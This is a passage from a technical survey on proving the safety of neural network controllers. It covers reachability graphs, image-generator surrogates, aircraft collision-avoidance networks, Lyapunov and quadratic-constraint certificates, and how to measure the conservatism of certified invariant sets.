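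To build the graph, the tool starts with an edge between every two cells and deletes those it can prove impossible. For each pair, one solver proposes which ReLUs are active, and a second checks whether any state in the first cell could move into the second with those ReLUs active. When the second solver finds a contradiction, it returns a short explanation that rules out many other proposals at once. The tool also tests groups of target cells before testing them individually.

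The guarantee holds for unlimited time because the tool keeps removing predecessors of unsafe cells until there are none left to remove. It covers the robot's position at each time step and assumes a linear plant without disturbance, an exact map and noise-free readings. The published algorithm marks as unsafe only the cells that meet an obstacle or the boundary of the floor, so the proof also needs the robot's other state variables, such as its speed, to stay within the range that the cells cover. Sun and colleagues warn that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of beams and obstacle corners.

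### Replacing the camera with a generative model

In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, a network replaced the taxiing aircraft's camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) also uses such a network, but this one can produce many images for the same state, because lighting and surface marks vary even when the aircraft is in the same place. The aircraft taxies at 5 m/s. The control network estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from each image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

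They trained the image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers that represent everything else that changes the picture. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. To make this tractable, the team had simplified the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original pictures were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, while the controller reads 8 × 16 pixels in grey, and that a small network imitates the original generator.

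The team divided the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and all values of the two extra inputs. Because sine and tangent only increase over the relevant range, the extreme angles give a box that contains all the next states.

Katz and colleagues analysed the graph both backward and forward. The backward analysis, which follows a method from *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. They call the other cells inconclusive. In most of the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn. The forward analysis started with the aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline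 and 10 degrees of the right heading. After 16 seconds, the reachable cells had settled into a small group near the centre.

Both results hold for unlimited time and for any sequence of images the generator can produce, but not necessarily for real images. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest image the generator can make, and expected few exact matches. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. All the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

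Better generators are the subject of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. The extra inputs of their image model are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. Their main test is a car that must brake before an obstacle, with 10,000 cells over distance and speed. For the grey-image version they kept the earlier generator and improved the proof procedure:

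| Images | Method | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new image model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The tool uses these cells only as starting regions. It follows the states that each one leads to without enlarging them to whole cells after every step, which avoids the false paths of a graph, but the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. This limit matters little for braking, which is over once the car has stopped, but it matters more on a runway. Akinwande and colleagues define the taxiing problem over a 16-second window, although the earlier graph analysis had already covered all later time. They also state that no formal guarantee connects their image model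 with the camera it replaces.

### Collision avoidance

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems store their rules in large tables, which engineers compress into neural networks. Julian and Kochenderfer built two such systems, modelled on early versions of real ones, and searched forward through the cells of each system's state space. At every step they also added cells at the limit of sensing range, because an intruder aircraft can appear at any time.

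| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | climb or descend | turn left or right |
| Networks, each with five layers of 25 neurons | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions to the network verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Time for these questions | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Reachable cells stop changing | 29 s after the countdown | 115 s after the countdown |

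The countdown in the last row measures the time until the aircraft lose separation in the other direction, which is horizontal for VerticalCAS and vertical for HorizontalCAS. The networks' advice depends on the time remaining, so a steady set before zero would prove nothing about later steps. After zero, the loop follows the same rule at every step, so the steady set covers all later time and both guarantees are unbounded.

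For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used algebra to reduce the number of false edges. If h is the intruder's relative altitude and v is the pilot's own climb per second, an acceleration a changes them to h − v − a/2 and v + a. The acceleration cancels in the sum 2h + v when it is computed from these new values. Bounding this sum as well removes corners of the box that no acceleration could reach.

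The guarantees depend on how closely the aircraft follow the model. VerticalCAS stayed provably safe when the assumed accelerations were off by up to 5 ft/s², but not at 6 ft/s². With a three-second pilot delay, the analysis found possible collisions, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the earlier advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the system provably safe again. These results cover only intruders in level flight.

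The safety proof for HorizontalCAS was more fragile. It assumed fixed speeds and exact turn rates, and it failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. Networks retrained to warn earlier were proved safe with a turn-rate tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. The analysis could not prove safety against an intruder as fast as the pilot's own aircraft, partly because the graph included impossible paths that brought the intruder closer than it could really come.

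### Rounding what the network reads

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) change the loop slightly by rounding the state before it enters the network, which avoids both network bounds and false paths. There are then finitely many possible inputs, so the tool can run a network of any size or type on each one.

The tool analyses a system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 six-layer networks. It divides the collision states into pieces. For each piece, it computes exactly which states lead there in one second under a given command, keeps those where the rounded network issues that command, and repeats the step from the states it kept. If it reaches a state with an aircraft beyond the sensing range of 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it has found a collision path and stops. If every piece runs out of predecessors, no collision path of any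 length exists.

Because the tool tracks exact sets instead of whole cells, every path it finds is one the rounded loop can actually take. Unlike removing cells from a finite graph, the backward search might in theory go on forever, but Bak and Tran did not see this happen.

For the full range of speeds, which required about 1.27 million pieces, the search usually found a collision path in under a minute. The same starting states also led to collisions without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random simulation found collisions much less efficiently. Batches of 1.5 million runs produced an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft shared an altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical distance was changing.

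For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the tool proved the rounded loop safe in about 32 minutes, using 3.7 million pieces. The guarantee holds for unlimited time, but the proof checks for collisions only once a second and assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. It guarantees nothing about the original networks, so it would apply to a product only if the manufacturer built the rounding into it.

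With the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, a proof for these larger networks took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2 processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof took 227 processor-hours, but it covers networks that read the unrounded state.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the cells into training. The network receives the limits of the current cell as its input instead of the state itself, so it gives one action for the whole cell. The verification tool therefore runs the network once per cell, bounds the plant's motion under that action, and searches forward. The trained controllers eventually earned about the same reward as ordinary ones if the cells were small enough. Like the other training methods, this one can't be used on a controller that is already trained.

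The search covered every reachable cell in two of the four tasks. For a pendulum that starts almost upright, it took 2 seconds and 1,100 cells to prove that the pendulum stays within 90 degrees of vertical for unlimited time. For a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, the search took about 19 minutes and 1.3 million cells. The proof of another pendulum property failed because a successor cell contained velocities that the real pendulum would not have had, which created a false path.

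The other two tasks were a cart-pole and a platoon of four cars. Jin and colleagues stopped both searches at 10 million cells, after about four and six hours respectively, and report that the properties hold on the part explored. Since the search visits cells in order of the number of steps needed to reach them, this proves the properties for some finite number of steps, but they do not say how many. The unexplored cells could still lead to a fallen pole or a crash.

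## Finite-horizon reachability that ends in a certified region

Jin and colleagues stopped two of their searches at 10 million cells, so they did not establish what the loop does later. An analysis with a fixed horizon can still prove safety for unlimited time if its last set lies inside a region that the loop never leaves. The analyst first certifies this *terminal region*, an invariant set that contains no forbidden state and is usually small. A forward analysis then shows that every trajectory from the allowed initial states is in that region after N steps and avoids forbidden states on the way.

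The leader-follower experiment of Harapanahalli and colleagues has only the first part, certified sets that keep the vehicles near their resting point. These sets do not cover the journey around the obstacles. A forward analysis of that journey would complete the proof if its last set fitted inside a certified parallelotope.

Predictive control uses the same construction. Karg and Lucia train their network to imitate a predictive controller whose plans must all end in a region around the target. In that region, a simple linear controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), keeps the state and input within their limits. The guarantee for those plans does not extend to the network, which only approximates them, so the network's trajectories need a separate proof.

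### The joined proof on the running example

Let the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, start in [2, 3], and take T = [−0.2, 0.2] as the terminal region. From T, the next state has magnitude at most 0.14, so T is invariant with a margin of 0.06. After six steps the exact reachable set is [−0.124, 0.254], which extends beyond T. After seven steps it is [−0.125, 0.151], which lies inside T. T and the reachable sets up to that step all lie in the safe set [−5, 5], so the loop is safe for all time.

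The exact forward computation never ended on this loop, but that no longer matters, because the last set only has to fit inside T.

As with the containment test, the proof yields an invariant set, which is the union of T and the reachable sets before step N. In the example, this union is [−0.2, 3].

A larger terminal region shortens the forward analysis. With [−1, 1] in place of T, five steps are enough. With [−4, 4], no forward analysis is needed, because that interval contains all the initial states. Forward analysis is useful when nobody can certify an invariant set large enough to contain them all.

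### What has to match at the join

The reachability analysis and the terminal region's certificate must describe the same loop, including the same disturbance bound. Suppose an analyst certifies the terminal region only for |w| ≤ 0.05. The interval [−4.7, 4.7] passes that check and contains the starting state 4.6, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 drives the state from 4.6 out of the safe set in nine steps.

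The network must be the same too. Karg and Lucia correct the last layer after training, so both parts must use the corrected weights. They also build the input limits into the network with two extra layers. For limits of −1 and 1, the new output is

ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − u)) − 1,

which equals u between the limits and the nearer limit outside them. A proof about the original network would not cover this one.

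Some controllers have a state of their own. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train loops in which a second network estimates the plant's state from partial measurements. Their certified region therefore bounds both the plant's state and the estimation error. A forward analysis that ends in this region has to bound both, which doubles the number of variables.

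A set that is invariant under continuous control may not be invariant under a controller that acts only at intervals. If the terminal region is invariant from one reading of the state to the next, the forward analysis must show that the state is inside the region at a reading. The safety check must also cover the motion between readings, both before and after the state reaches the region.

Finally, the whole reachable set must lie in T, not just overlap it as it does in the example from step 3. Trajectories may enter T at different steps, however, because a trajectory that has entered T stays there. The analyst can therefore divide the initial set and follow each piece separately. Starts in [2, 2.5] are all in T after five steps, while those in [2.5, 3] need seven. The analyst can also delete the part of each computed set that lies in T and follow only the rest, until nothing is left.

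### Lyapunov functions as certificates

Any invariant set can serve as a terminal region, including the boxes, polytopes and learned hypercubes of earlier sections. Near a resting point, most methods use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. Each *sublevel set* of V, the set of states with V(x) < ρ for some constant ρ, is therefore invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

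A persistent disturbance prevents V from falling all the way to zero. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore allow for the disturbance in the condition. In its simplest form it is

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v,

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and v bounds the disturbance's effect on V. If V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most ρ − κρ + v, which does not exceed ρ as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. In the running example with V(x) = |x|, the condition holds on [−1, 1] with κ = 0.8 and v = 0.1. Every interval with a half-width from 0.125 to 1 is therefore invariant, which matches the exact lower limit. On [−4, 4] the largest possible κ is 0.05, and the same argument covers half-widths from 2 to 4.

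### Steps that leave the checked domain

A verifier can usually check the decrease of V only on a box. In discrete time, the next state may lie outside that box even though V has fallen. This happens with the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies distances by 0.8, when V is the distance from the origin and the verifier checks the square [−1, 1]². The corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13), so V falls from 1.41 to 1.13, but the new state is outside the square and has not been checked. This loop keeps shrinking the distance outside the square, but another loop might not, and a learned V can also have low values outside the box, where training did not shape it. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses the unstable loop x⁺ = 2x, analysed only on |x| ≤ 1/2, to show that a solution of conditions restricted to a region need not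 prove stability.

One remedy uses a larger box that contains every successor of the states in the checked box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compute c*, the lowest value of V between the two boxes. If a state in the checked box has V below c*, its successor has an even lower V, so the successor cannot lie between the boxes and must be in the checked box again. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the same construction. For the rotating loop, the successors of the square have coordinates up to 1.13, and the lowest V outside the square is 1, so the method certifies the disc of radius 1, which has an area of 3.14.

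Yang and colleagues make the box part of the certificate. Their invariant set consists of the states in the box with V(x) < ρ, and for every state in the box the verifier must prove that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls and the next state is in the box.

For the rotating loop, this works with ρ = 1.25, since a state closer than 1.25 to the origin moves to within 1 of it. The certified set is the square with its corners rounded off and has an area of 3.887. The largest invariant set in the square is an octagon with an area of 3.892.

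In continuous time, the state cannot leave the box without crossing its boundary. Li and colleagues require V to decrease inside the box, and they require the motion not to point outwards on the part of the boundary where V is at most ρ.

### The trouble near the resting point

V and its decrease both tend to zero at the resting point, so any fixed bounding error exceeds the decrease close enough to that point. On the running example without disturbance, with V(x) = |x|, one step lowers V by 0.8|x| near the origin. If a tool bounds the plant and the network separately on the cell [r − h, r], its bound on the next state is 0.2r + h. V is at least r − h on the cell, so the proof requires 0.2r + h < r − h, or h < 0.4r. Cell width must therefore shrink in proportion to distance from the origin. Ten cells on each side can cover the states from |x| = 1 down to |x| = 0.01, but no finite number can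 cover all the states down to the origin.

Many verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. They acknowledge that this does not establish convergence to the point itself, but a terminal region for a safety proof does not need convergence. To close the remaining gap, it is enough to prove that one step from the excluded neighbourhood leads into the certified sublevel set, which is an ordinary one-step check with a large margin.

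In continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only between levels c₁ and c₂. Together with the boundary condition, this proves that both sublevel sets are invariant and that every trajectory starting in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. The smaller set contains the region where the decrease would have been hard to verify with the solver.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, want convergence as well, so they join two certificates. Outside a ball of radius σ, an SMT solver checks a neural Lyapunov function. Inside, they replace the loop by its linearisation plus a remainder, whose size they bound through the curvature of the closed loop. A quadratic function zᵀPz, where z is the scaled state, then falls everywhere within some radius σ_loc. The join requires

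σ < σ_loc·√(λ_min(P)/λ_max(P)),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. The square root appears because the ball must fit inside an ellipsoid that itself fits inside the ball of radius σ_loc. If the ellipsoid is three times as long as it is wide, the root is 1/3, and a quadratic certificate that is valid up to 0.3 supports an excluded radius of just under 0.1.

In the published argument, Hu and colleagues take the curvature bound from the largest value among sampled states, which may miss the true maximum. They also define the bound only on the ball of radius σ but use it out to σ_loc. A guaranteed bound on the larger ball, for example from bound propagation, would fix both problems. The method also needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the curvature of a ReLU network is undefined where its affine pieces meet.

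Yang and colleagues prevent an offset in the trained loop by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the input that holds the plant there. They also bias the verifier towards splitting the box at the target, where the bounds must be tightest.

### Quadratic constraints

An older way to find V replaces each neuron with a quadratic inequality. On [−2, 2], the output z = clip(x, −1, 1) lies between x/2 and x, so

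(z − x/2)(x − z) ≥ 0.

For V(x) = x² and the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − z, expanding the squares gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 1.5·(z − x/2)(x − z) = −0.31x² − 0.15xz − 0.5z².

The right-hand side is negative unless x and z are both zero, and the term added on the left is never negative on [−2, 2]. So V falls at every state in the interval other than 0. The proof uses only the inequality for z, not the exact shape of clip.

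With many neurons and state variables, a computer finds the multipliers (here 1.5) and the matrix P in V(x) = xᵀPx by *semidefinite programming*, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) obtains ellipsoidal regions of attraction this way and describes the main trade-off, which is that a narrower input range for a neuron gives a tighter inequality, but the certified region must stay within that range. In the example, the inequality on [−2, 2] limits the loop's growth factor to 0.7. On [−4, 4], z only has to lie between x/4 and x, and the limit rises to 0.95. On [−5, 5], the limit reaches 1 and the proof fails. The paper suggests trying a series of ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

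*Reach-SDP* (2020) uses quadratic constraints to compute forward reachable sets for linear plants with neural controllers. An analyst could therefore describe the network with quadratic constraints in both the reachability and invariance parts of a joined proof.

### Learning from counterexamples

Quadratic constraints also allow functions that the network cannot compute, so they may reject a valid V. Chen and colleagues instead alternate between a *learner* that proposes V and an exact mixed-integer verifier. The learner looks for a matrix P for which V falls at a finite list of sampled states. For a fixed state x and successor x⁺, the condition

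(x⁺)ᵀP x⁺ < xᵀP x

is linear in P, so the learner solves a convex problem. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where V fails to fall, and any such state joins the list.

The rotating loop again serves as an example, with candidates of the form V = px² + qy². For p = 1 and q = 0.25, the state (0, 1) is a counterexample because it moves to (−0.566, 0.566), where V rises from 0.25 to 0.4. For V to decrease from this state, p and q must satisfy 0.32p + 0.32q < q, so this one counterexample rules out every candidate with q ≤ 0.47p.

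The learner chooses a P near the middle of the remaining candidates, so that each counterexample removes a substantial part of them. Chen and colleagues prove that if the valid matrices contain a ball of radius ε, the search succeeds within O(n³/ε²) rounds, where n is the dimension. If the search eliminates every candidate, no function of the chosen form works. The analyst can then use a richer form, in which V is quadratic in the present state and the next k states together. For a piecewise affine loop and k = 1, V has a separate quadratic formula in each affine region, but the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of regions.

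### Training the controller and the certificate together

Yang and colleagues train V and the controller together, where V is either quadratic or a neural network built to be positive away from the target. During training, they search for violations using only gradients. Afterwards, they verify the result with α,β-CROWN and use bisection to find the largest ρ that passes. They report the first formal neural certificate for a pendulum whose controller observes only the angle. The pendulum's torque limit is a third of the maximum gravitational torque.

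The method is less useful for a controller that cannot change, as the comparison by Song and colleagues suggested.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare six forms of V, each trained with a small ReLU controller. Among these forms, a *PLNet* is built so that V lies between two quadratic functions, and an *input-convex* network has convex sublevel sets. To check a cell, they enclose the plant between affine bounds from α,β-CROWN and encode the networks in a mixed-integer program. After certification they enlarge the checked square one ring at a time, without retraining, until a ring fails. The results for three of the forms show how much area this enlargement adds, with failed runs counted as zero.

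| System | Form of V | Certified runs | Mean area | Mean area after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 5 of 5 | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | input-convex, with quadratic term | 4 of 5 | 34 | 212 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 5 of 5 | 60 | 324 |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 5 of 5 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Path tracking | input-convex, with quadratic term | 5 of 5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 5 of 5 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

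Across all six forms, 59 of the 60 runs succeeded within 15 minutes. Before enlarging, the certified regions cover only part of the checked squares, which have areas of 576 and 36. The shape of V explains much of this, because the lowest value of V just outside the square limits the largest usable sublevel set. Nearly round sets fill a square better than long thin ones. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli forced the PLNet's two quadratic bounds closer together, the enlarged pendulum region grew from 232 to 1,511.

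These are easy plants with two state variables. The pendulum's motor can produce about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, so the areas are not comparable with those Yang and colleagues report for a weak motor. For path tracking, a plain quadratic function did best after enlarging, which is a reason to try one before training a neural certificate.

### Proving that a trained network reaches its target

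Karg and Lucia combine invariance with a finite horizon for a network that imitates a predictive controller. They connect k copies of the plant and the network in one mixed-integer program and maximise the state after k steps along the outward normal of each facet of a target polytope. If no maximum exceeds its facet's bound, all trajectories from the initial set are in the target at step k. The maxima are exact and no error accumulates, because the method does not over-approximate any intermediate sets.

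The drawback is that the number of binary variables grows with every step. The corrected network in their test has ten hidden neurons and two more for the input limits, so each step adds at most 12 binary variables and a seven-step check would need at most 84.

The k-step program does not constrain the intermediate states. Karg and Lucia cover those with a one-step check that the ten-sided polygon of initial states is invariant, which by itself proves safety for unlimited time. Proving that the state also reaches a smaller target set establishes convergence, because near the equilibrium the corrected network behaves like the LQR and drives the state to rest. If the initial set were not invariant, the analyst would have to check each of the k steps for forbidden states.

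### When the forward error outgrows the terminal region

Most forward tools are not exact. Suppose a tool overestimates each end of the reachable interval by e at every step. Starting from [2, 3], the running example then enters the terminal region at these steps:

| Error per step, e | Inside [−1, 1] | Inside [−0.2, 0.2] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | step 5 | step 7 |
| 0.05 | step 6 | step 9 |
| 0.1 | step 7 | never |
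| 0.2 | step 9 | never |
| 0.3 | never | never |

Near the origin, the computed half-width settles at (0.1 + e)/0.8. This is below 0.2 only if e is less than 0.06, the margin of [−0.2, 0.2], so the join depends on the margin in the same way as the one-step check. A longer horizon does not relax this limit on e. In the last row, the failure begins earlier, where the loop stretches distances by 1.2. The computed upper end starts at 3 and stays there because the error cancels the inward motion.

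In several dimensions, the shapes of the reachable set and the certified region can prevent one from fitting inside the other. For the rotating loop, a box redrawn after each step keeps growing, so it never fits inside the disc of radius 1, which can hold only square boxes with half-widths up to 0.707. Checking whether a box lies in a sublevel set is also harder than comparing intervals. If V is quadratic or input-convex, evaluating it at the box's 2ⁿ corners is enough, but for other networks a verifier has to bound V over the whole box. The thin PVTOL sets of Song and colleagues would be hard to reach with a method that uses boxes.

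Splitting the initial states, bounding several steps together and enlarging the terminal region make entry easier to prove. But none of them can prove entry into a small terminal region from an initial state whose trajectory may stay outside it forever. In the running example, a steady disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at 4.5, so the trajectory stays safe but never enters [−0.2, 0.2]. From 4.4, the worst trajectory takes 22 steps to enter, and the upper bound computed by a tool with an error of 0.02 per step would never decrease.

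## How often invariant sets are found and how much they leave out

All these methods can fail to prove safety for a loop that is safe for all time. Even a successful proof may cover only a small part of the states from which the loop stays safe. Published experiments usually count successes, but few measure how much of this safe region the certified set leaves out.

### Successes out of attempts

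In this table, a success is a proof of safety for unlimited time. A "given" controller is one that nobody changed to make the proof work.

| Study and task | Controller | State variables | Network | Noise or disturbance | Proved | Time limit or time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and colleagues, bouncing ball | given | 2 | 2×32 | none | 11 of 11 | limit 300 s |
| Bacci and colleagues, cruise control | given | 6 | 2×64 | none | 20 of 22 | limit 300 s |
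| Bacci and colleagues, cruise control | given | 6 | 2×64 | readings off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | limit 300 s |
| Bacci and colleagues, cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | given | 4 | 2×64 | none | 3 of 6 | limit 300 s |
| Zhou and Tripakis, maze | given | 2 | 2×32 to 2×1,024 | none | 8 of 9 | limit 1 hour |
| Zhou and Tripakis, maze | given | 2 | 2×32 to 2×1,024 | movement scaled by 0.5 to 1 | 9 of 9 | limit 1 hour |
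| Harapanahalli and colleagues, leader and follower | given | 8 | 2×100 | up to 0.005 | 1 of 1 | took 0.38 s |
| Teuber and colleagues, car following | given | 2 | 2×64 and 4×64 | none | 1 of 2 | took 47 and 87 s |
| Song and colleagues, pendulum | given | 2 | 128 neurons | none | 20 of 20 | limit never reached |
| Song and colleagues, cart-pole | given | 4 | 128 neurons | none | 20 of 20 | limit never reached |
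| Song and colleagues, PVTOL | given | 6 | 24 neurons | none | 5 of 5 | limit never reached |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli, pendulum and path tracking | trained for the proof | 2 | 177 parameters | none | 59 of 60 | limit 15 min |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan, platoon | trained for the proof | 8 to 56 | shared, 6 inputs | 10% of acceleration | 5 of 5 | took up to 25 min |

These results can't be combined into a meaningful success rate because what counts as an attempt differs between studies. Zhou and Tripakis checked one hand-picked box per network. Song and colleagues ran a full search for each controller, using settings for each plant that they describe as best effort. Ledesma Martin and Pauli count a run as successful if any candidate passes within 15 minutes, and they continue training with the counterexamples after each failed check. Their published averages imply 245 checks for the 59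 successful runs, so about one candidate in four passed in those runs. On the pendulum, a PLNet passed the first check in every run, while one form of V based on an ordinary ReLU network needed more than nine checks on average.

The rates also depend on which networks researchers try to verify and how they count them. Engineers rarely try to verify a controller that performs badly in simulation, so a published rate usually describes networks that have already passed some test. Teuber and colleagues' retrained car-following network, which passed everywhere except in a small region, could count as a success, a failure or a new attempt. A single published success, such as the leader-follower system, does not show how many networks or candidate sets failed before it. Song and colleagues are clearer on this point because they tested as many controllers as they report training.

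The failures also mean different things for safety. The one failure in the maze refuted only the box, so the loop may still be safe. Six of the eight aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues checked broke the rules of the control envelope, which can, but does not always, lead to a near-collision. For the 17 noisy cruise controllers without a proof, the check gave no answer or reached the time limit, so nobody knows how many are unsafe. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's one failed run had a 15-minute limit and might have succeeded with more time.

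Comparisons within a study, such as the one between the two cruise control rows, are more informative because the tool and the time limit stay the same, but the samples are still small. A method that worked on only 55 per cent of controllers of some kind would still succeed on five independent ones in a row about one time in 20. One that worked on 86 per cent would succeed on 20 in a row about as often.

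### The conservatism ratio

The *conservatism ratio* of a certified set is its volume divided by the volume of the largest invariant set inside the safe set. In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and safe set [−5, 5], the largest invariant set is [−4.5, 4.5]. The interval [−4.4, 4.4] therefore has a ratio of 97.8 per cent.

The ratio depends on the specification, because the whole state space is invariant when no states are forbidden. Song and colleagues instead compare the size of their sets with a preferred size. They acknowledge that the largest possible size would be a better reference, but leave computing it to future work. For a region of attraction, the natural reference is the set of all states from which the loop converges, and this set does not depend on which states are considered safe.

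For most trained networks, nobody knows the largest invariant set exactly, so an analyst has to estimate it. The three main ways to do this produce different errors.

An exact piecewise affine computation repeatedly removes the states that can escape. If the analyst stops it early, the remaining set still contains the largest invariant set, so the estimated ratio may be too low but not too high.

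A *Hamilton-Jacobi* computation gives each point on a grid of states a value, which is the smallest distance to the edge of the safe set along the worst trajectory from that point. The value is negative if the trajectory leaves the safe set. The tool updates the values until they settle and interpolates between grid points. States with a value of at least zero form the estimated invariant set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write that such methods have strong theoretical guarantees but require a lot of computation when the grid has many dimensions.

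A grid can overestimate or underestimate the largest invariant set. Suppose the grid for the running example contains only whole numbers. The value at 4 is 1, because a trajectory from there never comes closer to the edge. The value at 5 is −0.1, because the next state can be 5.1. A straight line between these values crosses zero at 4.91, although the largest invariant set ends at 4.5. The error arises because the true value jumps from 0.5 to a negative number just above 4.5, while the interpolated value falls gradually. If the tool instead assigns −10 to every forbidden state, the line crosses zero at 4.09. The certified interval [−4.4, 4.4] would then seem larger than the largest possible invariant set.

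Dense simulation can show that a state is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe, so the region where simulation finds no failures tends to be larger than the true safe region. Comparing the certified set with this larger region makes the certified set look more conservative than it is.

The table shows what each estimate would imply for the certified interval [−4.4, 4.4]:

| Estimate of the largest invariant set | Estimated half-width | Apparent ratio |
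|---|---|---|
| Exact removal, stopped after 10 rounds | 4.581 | 96.0% |
| Grid with spacing 1 | 4.909 | 89.6% |
| Grid with spacing 1, forbidden states set to −10 | 4.091 | 107.6% |
| Grid with spacing 0.1 | 4.583 | 96.0% |
| Simulation without disturbance | 5 | 88.0% |
| True set | 4.5 | 97.8% |

Bounds from both sides avoid having to trust a single estimate. If C is the certified set, I is any invariant set inside the safe set and O is a set that contains the largest one, then

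vol(C)/vol(O) ≤ conservatism ratio ≤ vol(C)/vol(I).

After 20 rounds on the running example, the shrinking search had reached a half-width of 4.513 and the growing search had reached 4.409. The smaller interval therefore covers at least 97.7 per cent of the largest invariant set, which can be proved without knowing the exact limit.

Ye and colleagues compute such inner and outer sets for plants with a free input. They also prove that, as the boxes shrink, their test eventually accepts any state from which some input leads strictly inside the current set. Dividing the volume of the certified boxes by the total volume of the certified and undecided boxes would give a lower bound on the ratio, but they do not publish these volumes. This bound could also be misleading for a given controller, because the largest control-invariant set may contain states that the controller cannot keep safe.

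Song and colleagues estimate the volume of a curved certified set by sampling, which adds error. They draw random states from a box around the set and calculate the share p that falls inside. With N samples, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pN)). The median PVTOL set fills only about 0.3 per cent of the box given by its median widths, so the relative standard error would be 18 per cent with 10,000 samples and 1.8 per cent with a million.

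### What published volumes can show

The most useful published figures are the areas that Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified for the same loop before and after enlarging the checked square. The loop's true region of attraction is at least as large as the second area, so dividing the first area by the second gives an upper limit on the share of the true region that the first certificate covered. The percentages below use areas averaged over five runs.

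| Form of V | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| PLNet | at most 16% | at most 56% |
| Input-convex, with quadratic term | at most 16% | at most 57% |
| Input-convex, with absolute-value term | at most 20% | at most 67% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | at most 21% | at most 62% |
| ReLU network with absolute-value term | at most 22% | at most 87% |
| Quadratic | at most 19% | at most 22% |

On the pendulum, the first certificates missed at least about four fifths of the region. A higher limit does not mean a better certificate. The form with the smallest path-tracking regions has the 87 per cent limit because the enlargement failed at the first ring in four of its five runs.

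The enlarged regions may also be much smaller than the true ones. For the pendulum, the procedure stops at a square with half-width 30, regardless of how the loop behaves beyond it. The published averages for the quadratic form match four runs that reached this limit and one that stopped at 16. Those four runs don't measure how much farther the region extends.

On average, the enlarged pendulum region for the PLNet is 2.5 times as large as the one for the quadratic form of V, while for path tracking the quadratic region is 2.3 times as large as the PLNet's. But each form of V has its own trained controller, so a larger region may come from a controller that stabilises more states, a V that covers more of them, or both. Isolating the effect of V would require certifying the same fixed controller with each form.

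The segway comparison has the same problem. The set that Harapanahalli and Coogan certified has about 1 per cent of the volume of FI-ODE's, but the two methods trained different controllers, so the smaller set might still cover most of the largest invariant set possible for its own loop.

### How small losses compound

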